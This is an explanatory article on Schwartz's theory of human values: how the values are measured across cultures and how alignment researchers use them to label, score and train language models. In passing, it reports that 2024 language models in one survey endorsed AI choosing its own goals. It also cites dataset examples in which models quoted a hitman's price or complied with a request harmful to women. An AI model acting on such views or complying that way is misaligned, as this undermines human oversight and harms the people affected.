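# Psychological Theories of Human Values in AI Alignment Data and Training

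## Values in psychology and the training of language models

Psychological theories of human values list the basic goals that people consider important in life and describe how those goals support or oppose one another. Shalom H. Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published the best-known theory in 1992, and the European Social Survey has included a short questionnaire based on it since 2002. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, use such lists to label text with the values it expresses, score the output of language models (the programs behind chatbots), and train models towards chosen values. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers use the words "values" and "preferences" in somewhat different senses, which causes much confusion.

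### What psychologists mean by a value

Schwartz defines a value as a desirable goal that holds across situations, varies in importance and serves as a guiding principle in a person's life. Values are beliefs, but Schwartz stresses in *Basic Human Values* that they are tied to feelings. For example, someone who values independence gets upset when it is threatened. People judge actions, policies and each other by their values, usually without reflection. According to Schwartz (2022), they become aware of their values mainly when a choice brings two of them into conflict.

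Norms and attitudes are narrower than values because they concern particular actions, objects or situations. Honesty can matter at work, in sport and among friends, whereas an opinion about a fuel tax concerns only that tax. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2003) describes a problem with inferring values from attitudes. A popular four-question survey classified people as "materialists" or "postmaterialists", partly by whether they chose "fighting rising prices" as a goal for their country. When Clarke and colleagues replaced that item with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high, so the survey reflected the state of the economy as well as people's values.

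Personality traits describe what people are like, while values describe what they find important. The same word, such as "ambition" or "obedience", often names both, but a person can value creativity without being creative. Steinert (2023) adds in *Psychology and Value* that people may explain an action by citing a trait ("I'm impulsive"), but they need a reason to justify it, and they see values as reasons.

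Finally, a preference ranks particular options, such as tea over coffee or this answer over that one. Values may lie behind it, but they cannot be identified from the preference alone. In Schwartz's example, a person who picks "protecting freedom of speech" as the most important goal for society may be open-minded and tolerant, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. This matters for AI because language models are usually trained on preferences.

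### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz derived ten basic values, each with a central goal, from three things that any human group has to cope with: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with other people, and the survival and welfare of the group. Conformity, for instance, comes from the second and third, since people cannot live together unless they restrain impulses that would hurt others.

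| Basic value | Central goal | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | A student turns down the set essay topic and proposes her own |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | A couple never take the same holiday twice |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | A man spends Sunday morning in a hot bath |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | A saleswoman works late to top the monthly ranking |
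| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | A member runs for club treasurer to decide where the money goes |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | A tenant fits a second lock |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break rules | A guest says nothing about the burnt soup |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | A family keeps the fast its grandparents kept |
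| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | A man drives a friend to hospital at night |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | A woman gives money for flood victims in a country she has never visited |

Some of these values are similar, and anyone who labels text with them has to distinguish them. Benevolence covers people one has regular contact with, while universalism extends to strangers and nature. Achievement is about performing well in a concrete task, while power is about holding a dominant position. Conformity and tradition both mean deferring to social expectations, but conformity is deference to people such as parents, teachers or bosses, whose demands can change, and tradition is deference to customs handed down from the past. Helping a colleague could express benevolence or conformity, depending on whether the helper cares about the colleague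 or wants to avoid trouble.

Each basic value covers more specific value items. "Social justice" and "a world at peace" belong to universalism, while "wealth" and "authority" belong to power. Schwartz's first questionnaire had 56 items, its revision had 57, and some AI researchers use a list of 58.

Unlike a plain list of values, the theory explains which values conflict and which are compatible, because acting on one value has consequences for others. Someone who strives for personal success will often have less time for people who need help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Striving for success also tends to raise a person's standing over others, so achievement and power are easy to pursue together. Schwartz worked through such relations for all ten values and arranged them in a "value circle", in which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. The table follows the circle's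 order, and its last value, universalism, sits next to its first, self-direction, on the circle. (Tradition and conformity originally shared one segment, with tradition on the outside.) Schwartz adds that people do pursue opposed values, but only in different acts, at different times and in different settings.

The values in the circle fall into four groups, called higher-order values. Openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (power, achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence, universalism). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement.

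Because the values are arranged in a circle rather than a list, the theory predicts that if a behaviour correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the others should fall off in both directions around the circle. Schwartz tested this with 90 students in Israel, who each divided money between themselves and an unnamed member of their group. The cooperative choice cost the student a little and gave the partner the most. Benevolence had the highest correlation with cooperating (0.38) and power the lowest (−0.37), with the other eight values in between and in the expected order. Among students who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% cooperated; in each of the other three combinations, between 35% and 43% did. The four groups were small, so the percentages are rough, but they illustrate the central idea that predicting what a person will do requires knowing how much they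 care about both benevolence and the values that conflict with it. Studies in dozens of countries support the general shape of the circle, with exceptions that matter when researchers compare cultures.

Schwartz regards the circle of values as a continuum, like the colour wheel, which researchers can divide into as many values as they find useful. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides it into 19. It splits universalism into concern for equality and justice, protection of nature, and tolerance; self-direction into autonomy of thought and autonomy of action; power into dominance over people and control of resources; security into personal and societal security; conformity into keeping rules and not upsetting people; and benevolence into dependability and caring for others. It leaves stimulation, hedonism, achievement and tradition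 whole. It also adds two values: face, meaning the protection of one's public image, which lies between power and security, and humility, which lies between conservation and self-transcendence.

Dividing values more finely can change a finding. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued societal security tended to think that immigration had bad consequences, while valuing personal security did not predict that view. A single score for "security" would have hidden this difference. Researchers who don't need the detail can merge adjacent values back into the original ten values.

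### Measuring what matters to a person

In the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents directly rate abstract terms with short explanations, such as "equality (equal opportunity for all)", as guiding principles in their lives. The scale runs from 7 (of supreme importance) down to 0 (not important) and −1 (opposed to my values). In each list, respondents first pick their most and least important values as anchors for the rest. The survey takes 10 to 20 minutes and assumes that people have already put their values into abstract words, which many have not.

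Schwartz therefore developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which never mentions values. It describes a person in a sentence or two, for example someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and asks, "How much like you is this person?" The six answers run from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Children as young as 11 can complete it. It also let Schwartz check that the circle was not a by-product of his first method. The original has 40 portraits, and the European Social Survey's version had 21. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025), in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, report that the survey has since moved to 20 shorter, gender-neutral items, which yield scores for both the ten and the 19 values.

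Raw answers to either questionnaire are hard to compare because some people rate nearly everything as important and others stay near the middle of the scale. Researchers' standard correction is to centre the answers by subtracting a person's average answer across all items from that person's score on each value. Suppose Anna and Ben answer a miniature questionnaire with one item for each of four values, where 6 means "very much like me".

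| | Benevolence | Security | Achievement | Power | Own mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, raw | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben, raw | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Anna, centred | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Ben, centred | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Anna and Ben have the same raw score for achievement, but after centring, achievement is Ben's top priority and only average for Anna. Both also gave power a 4, which is Anna's lowest score. Centred scores measure value priorities, meaning how important each value is to a person relative to that person's other values. Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that researchers usually want these priorities because values relate to behaviour through trade-offs, which depend on relative importance.

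Centring removes the difference between a person who cares intensely about everything and one who cares mildly about everything. Whether that loses useful information depends on what a person's average answer reflects. Researchers have interpreted it as a nuisance, a response style, a wish to look good, or some other construct (Rudnev, 2021, *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*). GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the survey's 21-item scale, recommends centred scores for comparing people or groups and raw scores for studying how the values relate to one another.

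### Tuning a language model on human judgements

Developers first train a language model to continue text from an enormous collection. The resulting model can continue an abusive message as readily as a kind one, so developers train it further to make some responses more likely than others. They usually begin with example answers for the model to imitate, then use comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Increasingly, another AI model does the marking, which is cheaper. The two responses, with the better one marked, form a preference pair.

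From many thousands of pairs the developers train a second model, the reward model, which assigns any response a number, *r*. The standard method assumes that the gap between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one response to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the judges' choices as well as possible.

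The next stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. The reward model only approximates the judges' preferences and is least reliable on text unlike anything they saw, so without the penalty the language model could learn to produce responses that score high but that no person would like.

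Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. If reinforcement learning with the penalty worked perfectly, the reward for each response y would equal β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)), plus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives response y, π₀(y) is the probability before this training, and β is the strength of the penalty. The earlier formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the shared term cancels out. Developers can therefore substitute this expression for the rewards and train the model directly on the pairs. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against the model's starting probabilities.

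With either method, the mark on a pair records which response won but not why. One judge may favour a response for its kindness and another for its respect for the law, yet both judgements are recorded as the same mark. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on what the judges look for. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Value FULCRA* that the most widely adopted standard was "helpful, honest and harmless", which Askell and colleagues proposed in 2021. Yao and colleagues observed that, in practice, developers turn this standard into concrete safety criteria, such as fairness and privacy protection, and into lists of known risks, including hate speech, financial crime, drug abuse and violence.

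### The case for basic values as a training target

Yao and colleagues argued that basic values should replace such lists, and chose Schwartz's ten as their first example. They proposed describing each response with a value vector, ten numbers that show whether the text supports (+1), opposes (−1) or has no clear connection with (0) each basic value. Developers would then choose a target vector and train the model to match it. This is a new use of the theory, because Schwartz's questionnaires measure how much a value matters to a person, not whether a text supports it.

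Their first criterion is clarity, meaning that an alignment goal should be an unambiguous, precise and comprehensive proxy for human values. They wrote that existing principles cover a limited number of scenarios and can conflict with each other. For example, "helpful" and "harmless" can conflict when a user asks a chatbot how to pick a lock. They argue that basic values do better because these values derive from universal requirements of human life and can combine to describe any human desire. This argument depends on Schwartz's list being complete, which Schwartz considers likely but says nobody can test definitively. Basic values can also conflict, since Schwartz's circle places some in opposition to others, but developers would know in advance where to expect these conflicts.

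Yao and colleagues considered a goal adaptable if it remains useful across cultures and as norms shift and models gain new abilities. A list of risks contains only what people have already noticed, often from within one culture. With ten fixed dimensions, developers could change the weights to represent another country or situation, and could in principle catch a harm that no list yet names. For this to work, the dimensions must mean the same thing across cultures, and training must be able to move a model along one dimension without shifting the others in unwanted ways.

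The last claim is about transparency, that developers could trace a risky response to the values behind it. In one example from the paper's data, a model was asked how much a hitman costs and gave a price range. A conventional safety label would only mark this answer as unsafe, while the paper's labels mark it as supporting achievement and opposing conformity and security. This gives a developer more information if the labels are right, but it is not obvious that quoting a price for murder expresses achievement.

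## How well Schwartz's list holds up across cultures

A developer who gives a model different value weights for Brazil and Japan assumes that "benevolence" and "security" mean the same thing in both countries. Schwartz and collaborators on every inhabited continent have been testing that assumption since the late 1980s. Their evidence supports the broad shape of the value circle much better than it supports comparing countries' average scores.

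### The map of 56 items

*Universals in the content and structure of values* (Schwartz, 1992) presented data from 20 countries and concluded that the basic values had reasonably equivalent meanings in most groups. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) described the method and extended the test to 97 samples from 44 countries, with 25,863 respondents. Schoolteachers made up 41 of the samples and university students 42, so the respondents had more schooling than most of their compatriots. Schwartz limits the test to contemporary literate cultures.

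Respondents rated the 56 value items in Schwartz's first questionnaire. Local researchers translated it, and in nearly every case a second translator put the translation back into English so Schwartz could check it. He also encouraged his collaborators to add values from their own culture that they thought he had missed.

For each sample, a program calculated the correlation between the ratings of every pair of items, which makes 1,540 correlations for 56 items. It then placed the items as points on a plane, with highly correlated items close together and weakly or negatively correlated ones far apart. If people who care about "an exciting life" also tend to care about "a varied life", those two points end up near each other. The program used only the ratings to place the points, with no input from the theory.

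Schwartz first applied his theory at the next step, when he drew boundaries around clusters of points. He accepted a region as one of his ten values if at least 70% of its items were ones he had judged in advance to express that value. He then divided the map into wedges and compared their order with the value circle.

On the average map of the first 36 samples, all ten values had their own region. Tradition lay outside conformity, which contradicted an earlier version of the theory, so Schwartz revised it. But averaging hides patterns specific to one country, so single samples are a harder test. All ten values had their own region in only 29% of the 97 samples. The most common result, in 39%, was that eight values had their own region and the other two shared one.

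Values that shared a region were usually neighbours on the circle. In 84% of samples, every value had either its own region or one that it shared with a neighbour. Achievement had its own region in 94% of samples, but benevolence had one in only 63% and conformity in 60%.

Schwartz scored the order of the values in each sample by counting how many swaps of neighbouring values would turn the sample's circle into the theoretical one. Ten samples needed none, and the median was 1.7. Every sample did better than chance except a group of teachers in Taiwan, who needed seven swaps. But this is a lenient standard, because a circle six swaps away from the theory still passes. The two large oppositions held more consistently, with openness to change opposite conservation in 96 of the 97 samples and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence in 94. Western samples fitted the full order somewhat better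 than those from the Far East and South America, but samples from one country could also differ widely. In China, for example, teachers in Guangzhou needed 1.5 swaps, while teachers in Hebei needed six.

Drawing boundaries by hand leaves room for a researcher to see what he hopes to see, but the method still led Schwartz to reject one value. He had included items for an eleventh value, spirituality, but they formed a region in only 42% of samples, even after he relaxed the rule for it, so he left it off the list. Collaborators added their own items in 19 samples, and almost all of these fell in the region of an existing value, such as "chastity" in tradition and "clever" in achievement, which is some evidence that the list is complete. The exception was a set of four items about good citizenship, which formed a region of their own among Polish teachers but fell within security among Polish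 students.

Individual items are less dependable than the ten values. Of the 56 items, 44 lay in the expected region in at least three-quarters of samples, but "self-respect" did so in only 36% and "healthy" in 57%. Schwartz and colleagues later found the health item far from the other security items in 45% of a larger set of 255 samples. Schwartz and Sagiv (1995), in *Identifying culture-specifics in the content and structure of values*, reported that about 16% of items stray from their usual value in the average sample. A dataset labeled with single items therefore takes on more cultural variation than one labeled with the ten values.

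### Nineteen values in 49 groups

The first test of the 2012 refinement into 19 values was narrower. Schwartz and colleagues recruited 6,059 people, almost two-thirds of them students, in 15 convenience samples from seven European countries (counting Turkey), Israel, New Zealand and the United States. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers assign each item to a value beforehand and check how well that assignment reproduces the correlations in the data.

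The original 57 items fell short of the usual standard on one measure of fit. The researchers dropped nine of them and moved another, about loyalty to close others, from dependability to caring. The revised model met the 0.90 threshold on a six-point answer scale (0.915) and just missed it on an 11-point scale (0.892). Choosing items after seeing the data makes a good fit easier to get, so the result needed to be confirmed with new respondents. The theory's order of values was also partly wrong. It placed universalism next to self-direction, but benevolence was there instead in all 15 samples. In three of them, though, the tolerance part of universalism stayed where the theory put it.

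Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) ran the larger test with a revised 57-item questionnaire. Between 2017 and 2020, 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups answered it in 32 language versions. Most were again convenience samples that other researchers had collected for their own studies. On the pooled map, the 19 values appeared in exactly the theoretical order Schwartz had drawn in 2016.

They then compared each group's map with the pooled one using a numerical index of similarity, which doesn't require hand-drawn boundaries. Scores above 0.90 conventionally count as a match. All 49 groups matched on the first dimension, which runs from concern with social outcomes to concern with personal ones. Forty matched on the second, which separates growth values from self-protection values. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines scored below 0.85 on this second dimension, a clear mismatch.

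The match on the second dimension was better in more developed societies, with a correlation of 0.48 with the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that development gives people more freedom to choose goals of growth and expression. But a questionnaire that works less well in poorer countries would produce the same correlation, and these data cannot separate the two explanations.

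The model for self-enhancement, which distinguishes achievement, dominance over people and control of resources, fitted worst. It met all three standards of fit in only 22 of the 49 groups, and it too fitted worse in less developed societies. Schwartz and Cieciuch speculate that where resources are scarce, people have less reason to distinguish between kinds of self-interest. They also found that the wording of the items contributed, because "have ambitions" and "be successful" are closer to each other than to the third achievement item, which is about having other people recognise what one achieves. Once they allowed for such overlaps, the model fitted in every group.

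Schwartz and Cieciuch also checked whether a person's answers to the items for one value agree with each other. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the items agree more closely. Because each value had only three items, they accepted any alpha above 0.60, and 15 of the 19 values passed in at least 41 groups. Achievement passed in 27, personal security in 16 and humility in four. They suspect that humility is too mixed a motive for three similar items to capture, because it borders on both obedience and concern for others.

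Merging the 19 values back into ten gives more internally consistent scores, with an average alpha of 0.76. Alphas are lower for the older instruments, at 0.64 for the 40-portrait questionnaire, 0.61 for the original survey of abstract terms and 0.57 for the 21-item version in the European Social Survey. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review that covered 34 articles using Schwartz's instruments, likewise found that the portrait questionnaires performed best. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the revised questionnaire to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60 and report in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* that it measured all 19 values consistently.

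### Which scores researchers can compare

Two countries can share the same circle and still use the answer scale differently. Psychologists test for this under the name measurement invariance, the condition that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. The usual model treats each answer as a straight line plus noise:

answer = intercept + loading × strength of the value + noise

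The loading is how much the answer rises when the value is one unit stronger. The intercept is the part of the answer that does not depend on the value. It can be higher in a country where courtesy requires everyone to say that rules matter.

Suppose an item about following rules has a loading of 0.8 in two countries, but an intercept of 1.0 in the first and 1.6 in the second. A person with a conformity strength of 3 will answer 3.4 on average in the first country and 4.0 in the second, a gap of 0.6 between people who care equally about conformity. People within the same country can still be compared, because someone one unit stronger in conformity answers 0.8 higher on average in both countries. If the loading in the second country were 0.4, the sizes of these differences could not be compared between countries either, because the same difference between two people would look half as large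 in the second.

Researchers therefore test for invariance in stages, each stricter than the last.

| Level | What has to match across groups | What researchers can then compare | Result in the 49 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items go with which value | Whether people distinguish the same values | Passed, though self-enhancement needed adjustments |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How values correlate with other things, such as attitudes | Passed, except that self-enhancement narrowly missed after adjustments |
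| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores | Failed for all four higher-order values |

Scalar invariance failed by a wide margin. Forcing the intercepts to be equal lowered the main index of fit by roughly 0.07 to 0.12, while the rule Schwartz and Cieciuch adopted allows a drop of at most 0.01. They had expected this, since exact equality rarely holds across so many groups, and they point out that smaller sets of similar countries may pass. An earlier study of eight Westernised countries found full or partial scalar invariance for ten of the 19 values across most of them. Newer statistical methods also tolerate small differences in intercepts. But researchers can't assume scalar invariance for a given set of countries without testing it on data from those countries.

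Metric invariance does not seem to be enough for comparing how groups rank values, although Schwartz and Cieciuch hold that it allows this comparison too. In the example above, the higher intercept would raise conformity's place in the second country's ranking as well as its average score. Centring the answers would not remove the shift, because the shift affects conformity more than the other values. A national ranking of values is therefore safer to use as a rough guide than as a precise target for a model.

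The European Social Survey's 21-item version of the questionnaire has the best national samples, but studies of it could distinguish only seven values and had to merge some neighbouring pairs, as Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) recount in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*. Those seven values reached metric but not scalar invariance. A ten-value profile of a European country from this version therefore contains distinctions that the survey did not reliably make.

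### Shared motives and different priorities

Average priorities are surprisingly similar around the world, even allowing for these problems. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) ranked the ten values by their average importance across many nations and found that 83% of samples had a correlation of at least 0.80 with this common ranking. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism ranked highest. The same three rank highest in the data from the 49 groups, and tradition and power rank lowest. Schwartz and Bardi conclude that a group's priorities are informative only when compared with this baseline. For example, we learn little about a country from the fact that it puts benevolence first, because most countries do.

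Individuals differ far more than these averages do, so a developer can infer fairly little about what someone values from where they live. The 49 groups differed most on tradition, where the middle half of their averages spanned about 0.6 of a point on the six-point scale. In the 2012 data, individual scores for tradition had a standard deviation of 1.1, so the middle half of individuals spanned around 1.5 points. For independence of thought, the spans were about 0.3 for groups and 1.0 for individuals. The comparison is rough because the samples and questionnaires differ, and some of the gap between groups comes from unequal intercepts or from who happened to answer. Ronald Fischer and Schwartz reached a similar conclusion in 2011 from three large international data sets, which showed more agreement than disagreement between countries on value priorities.

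In this research, "universal" means that in most of the literate societies psychologists have sampled, people distinguish a similar set of motives, and their answers show the same broad oppositions between them. Two people can share that structure and still disagree about hard choices because one puts security first and the other freedom. The finding also does not settle the philosophical and anthropological objections to universal values, which concern more than questionnaire answers.

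### From values to actions

Values predict behaviour only modestly. Even in the Israeli money-sharing experiment, benevolence accounted for only about 14% of the variation in cooperating. In three studies of everyday behaviour, Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found that the strength of the link differed greatly from value to value. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the behaviours that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related to theirs, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally.

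Bardi and Schwartz attribute the differences partly to social norms. Few people feel pressure to go parachuting, so those who do it probably like excitement. Most people help a friend who asks, even if they would rather not, so helping reveals less about their values. Likewise, a sentence in which someone does what everyone expects is poor evidence of that person's values, even when the act fits the definition of benevolence.

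Later work suggests that a single correlation may understate the link between values and behaviour for some people. In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, Lee, Bardi and colleagues accept that the relations are usually weak to moderate, but argue that they are stronger when the value is more important to the person. For example, a small difference in how much people value tradition should hardly affect behaviour among those who care little about it, but should matter more among those who care a great deal. They tested this in a large and varied sample by estimating the correlation separately at different levels of importance. If they are right, people's top priorities predict their behaviour better than their other values do.

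The actions that people associate with a value also vary from place to place. *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis‑Münstermann et al., 2026) cites work by Paul Hanel and colleagues in which both groups studied valued the environment, but people in Brazil thought first of saving water and people in the United Kingdom thought first of recycling. A labeller who infers the value from the action can therefore miss it. For example, someone from a rainy country might read a sentence about turning off the tap as being about thrift. However, Hanel and colleagues also found that students could match examples from another country to the right value. This suggests that the abstract meaning is shared and that labellers can learn unfamiliar examples if their instructions include some.

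Political texts are harder, because people who know the same examples may still read them differently. Scharfbillig and colleagues note that some people see a policy as humanitarian while others see it as harmful, even though political groups' value priorities overlap broadly. If a sentence announces that a country will admit more refugees, one reader could see it as supporting universalism and another as threatening security, and both would be applying Schwartz's definitions correctly.

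## Choosing a list of values

Researchers must choose a list of values before they can label the values a response expresses. Yao and colleagues train a model by comparing the value vector of each response with a target profile, so two responses with the same vector get the same score, even if they look very different to a reader. If a value has no label of its own, researchers cannot see it in the scores, and training cannot reliably strengthen it.

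Suppose a man uploads a colleague's medical letter and asks a chatbot whether she will be back at work by June. The chatbot replies that the letter doesn't include that information, and suggests asking her instead of sharing her letter. The reply is honest and protects the colleague's privacy. Most people would want both from a chatbot, but the well-known lists of values treat honesty and privacy very differently.

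### One reply under four theories

*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) uses a 58-item version of Schwartz's list, which puts honesty under benevolence and privacy under self-direction. A labeller who has only the ten basic values would therefore mark the reply as supporting benevolence and self-direction. If the chatbot had instead assured the man, with no evidence, that his colleague would be back in time, a labeller could mark that reply as supporting benevolence too, because it is comforting, even though it is dishonest. A model trained on these labels would not learn to prefer the honest reply.

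Privacy is no easier to label. Schwartz's questionnaires measure how much people value their own privacy, but here the privacy at stake is someone else's. A labeller could even decide that the reply opposes self-direction, because it discourages the man from doing what he wants. Labelling with the 58 items would solve both problems, but single items vary more across cultures.

Milton Rokeach, an American psychologist whose work Schwartz built on, published a list of 36 values in 1973. Half are "terminal" values, meaning end states worth reaching, such as freedom. The other half are "instrumental" values, meaning ways of behaving, such as being honest or logical. The list has a label for honesty but none for privacy. Rokeach also had nothing like the value circle, so a developer can't use his list to predict which values will conflict.

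Moral Foundations Theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and colleagues, concerns quick moral judgements rather than life goals. According to the theory, people everywhere share a few innate moral sensitivities, which cultures develop to different degrees. The usual five are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and many researchers add liberty. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) defines fairness as justice and reciprocity, and liberty as the defence of individual freedom against excessive control. Under those definitions, a labeller might count a lie as unfair and snooping as an attack on liberty, but neither honesty nor privacy has its own label. The theory also leaves out non-moral values such as achievement, pleasure and curiosity.

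Moral foundations theory may suit moral dilemmas better than Schwartz's theory does. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that Schwartz's theory mainly describes broad life goals, not the acute trade-offs people face in a dilemma.

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, compared national cultures on six dimensions, such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. His scores are averages for countries, and he warned against applying them to individuals. They can help a developer compare Brazil with Japan, but they are not suited to describing the values in a single reply.

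| List | What it describes | Honesty | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's ten basic values | Goals in a person's life | Part of benevolence | Part of self-direction |
| Rokeach's 36 values | End states and ways of behaving | Has its own label | No label |
| Moral Foundations Theory | Moral intuitions | No label; closest to fairness | No label; closest to liberty |
| Hofstede's six dimensions | Differences between national cultures | No label | No label |

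The lists also differ in length, and a longer one is not always better. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) audits reward models partly with the "Big Two", agency and communion, which roughly mean getting ahead and getting along. Researchers can measure each by counting words from dictionaries that experts have compiled. Two labels miss a great deal. But *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) notes that datasets based on Schwartz's theory have more labels than those based on moral foundations, and that many of these labels are rare, which makes them hard to detect in single sentences.

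### Adding values for machines

Shen and colleagues extended Schwartz's list after reviewing 411 alignment papers published between January 2019 and January 2024. They matched the values each paper studied to Schwartz's, but some had no match, because people want things from a tool that they don't pursue as goals in life. For these, Shen and colleagues added a fifth group, "Desired Values for AI Tools", to Schwartz's four higher-order values. It contains usability, which covers being useful and adapting to the user, and human-likeness, which covers autonomy, awareness and being understandable.

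The matching also showed that none of the 411 papers studied loyalty, humility, obedience, health or protecting the environment. A list drawn only from what AI researchers write about would have left out all five, which is a good argument for starting from a theory.

A follow-up, *A Framework of Fundamental Values for Human-AI Alignment* (2024), extended the review to 518 papers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarised the values in each paper, and one of the researchers checked the summaries. Two other researchers then removed anything that matched one of Schwartz's values or did not meet his definition of a value. This left eleven new values, including "truthful", "prudent", "interpretability" and "customization", bringing the total to 69. To keep the questionnaire short, Shen and colleagues merged similar values into 49 statements, each about whether AI *should* do something.

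The result covers the medical letter better than the original ten values do, but it splits honesty across three categories. "Honesty" is under benevolence, defined as being truthful in words and actions. "Factuality" is under self-direction, defined as relying on accurate, verifiable facts, and "truthful" is under usability with the same wording. Two careful labellers could therefore follow the framework and still put the same honest reply under different basic values. Privacy stays under self-direction, although its new statement, about controlling access to personal information, fits the colleague's letter well. The added group has no position on the value circle, so the theory doesn't predict how its values relate to the others.

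Shen and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 72 people, who each answered it for two situations, such as AI use in healthcare or in a classroom. Most wanted AI to be "prudent", "truthful" and "honest", among other values. The first two were additions to Schwartz's list. People largely disagreed that AI should choose its own goals, which Schwartz counts as part of self-direction. The five language models in the study, all from 2024 or earlier, answered that it should. The sample is small, but the answers show why a list of human goals needs care when applied to a machine, since someone can value independence highly in their own life and still not want it in software.

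### Seven categories from philosophy

In *Value Imprint* (2024), Obi, Pant and colleagues rejected Schwartz's list altogether and built a new one to audit the preference data that developers use to train chatbots. They gave four reasons. First, values such as hedonism and stimulation describe human motivation in general, not exchanges between people and AI. Second, Schwartz's theory predates modern AI and does not include information seeking as a value. Third, it has no categories for accountability or for the civility that content moderation requires. Fourth, it does not translate directly into things an AI system can do.

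The argument about information is strong, since people use chatbots largely to find things out. The argument about civility is weaker, because Schwartz's value of conformity already covers much of it.

To build their own list, Obi and colleagues searched nine journals of philosophy, ethics and science studies for "human value". After removing duplicates, they had 2,326 items. They excluded 1,623 that they judged did not discuss values in a way relevant to AI, and others that were not research articles or whose text they could not get. They assigned one dominant value to each of the remaining 120 articles and grouped the values into seven categories.

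Five researchers then labelled 6,501 items from a public dataset from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, giving each item one category. On 200 items that all five labelled, their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Category | Share of the 6,501 items |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.7% |
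| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

Obi and colleagues concluded that the data emphasise useful information and underrepresent social and civic values. They worry that a model trained on few examples about justice will handle questions about it badly, for example in medicine or law enforcement. That concern is reasonable, since only 203 items were about justice or rights. But the labels seem to record the topic of a conversation more than the values the better response supports.

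The best evidence for this comes from the next stage, in which they trained a classifier on their labels and applied it to the whole dataset. The dataset contains pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so if the labels captured what made one response better, each value's share should differ between the two sides, but the shares are almost identical. Wisdom and knowledge make up 33.84% of the preferred side and 33.71% of the rejected side, and justice and rights make up 1.76% of both. However, the classifier read at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each text, and the two texts in a pair differ only towards the end, so in longer conversations it probably never reached the part that differs.

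The labels also don't record whether a response supports or opposes a value. In one item, a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the preferred response complied. The researchers labeled this item as civility and tolerance. They rightly cite it as a reason to audit such data, but a developer who counted it as an example of civility would train the model on the opposite. Yao and colleagues avoid this problem by using plus and minus signs in their value vectors.

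The seven categories do not help much with the medical letter either. Obi and colleagues do not list honesty as a value, although they list integrity and trustworthiness under duty. They also list privacy under duty, but count it among human rights when they describe their findings.

### Collecting values from real conversations

Researchers can also avoid a theorist's blind spots by looking at what chatbots do and naming the values afterwards. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude in one week of February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to make subjective judgements. A Claude model then labelled the values in Claude's responses in each conversation, using one to four words per value. For example, if a user complained about a role at work that didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping it, the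 label might be "personal agency". Human reviewers checked a sample and found the labels accurate 98.8% of the time.

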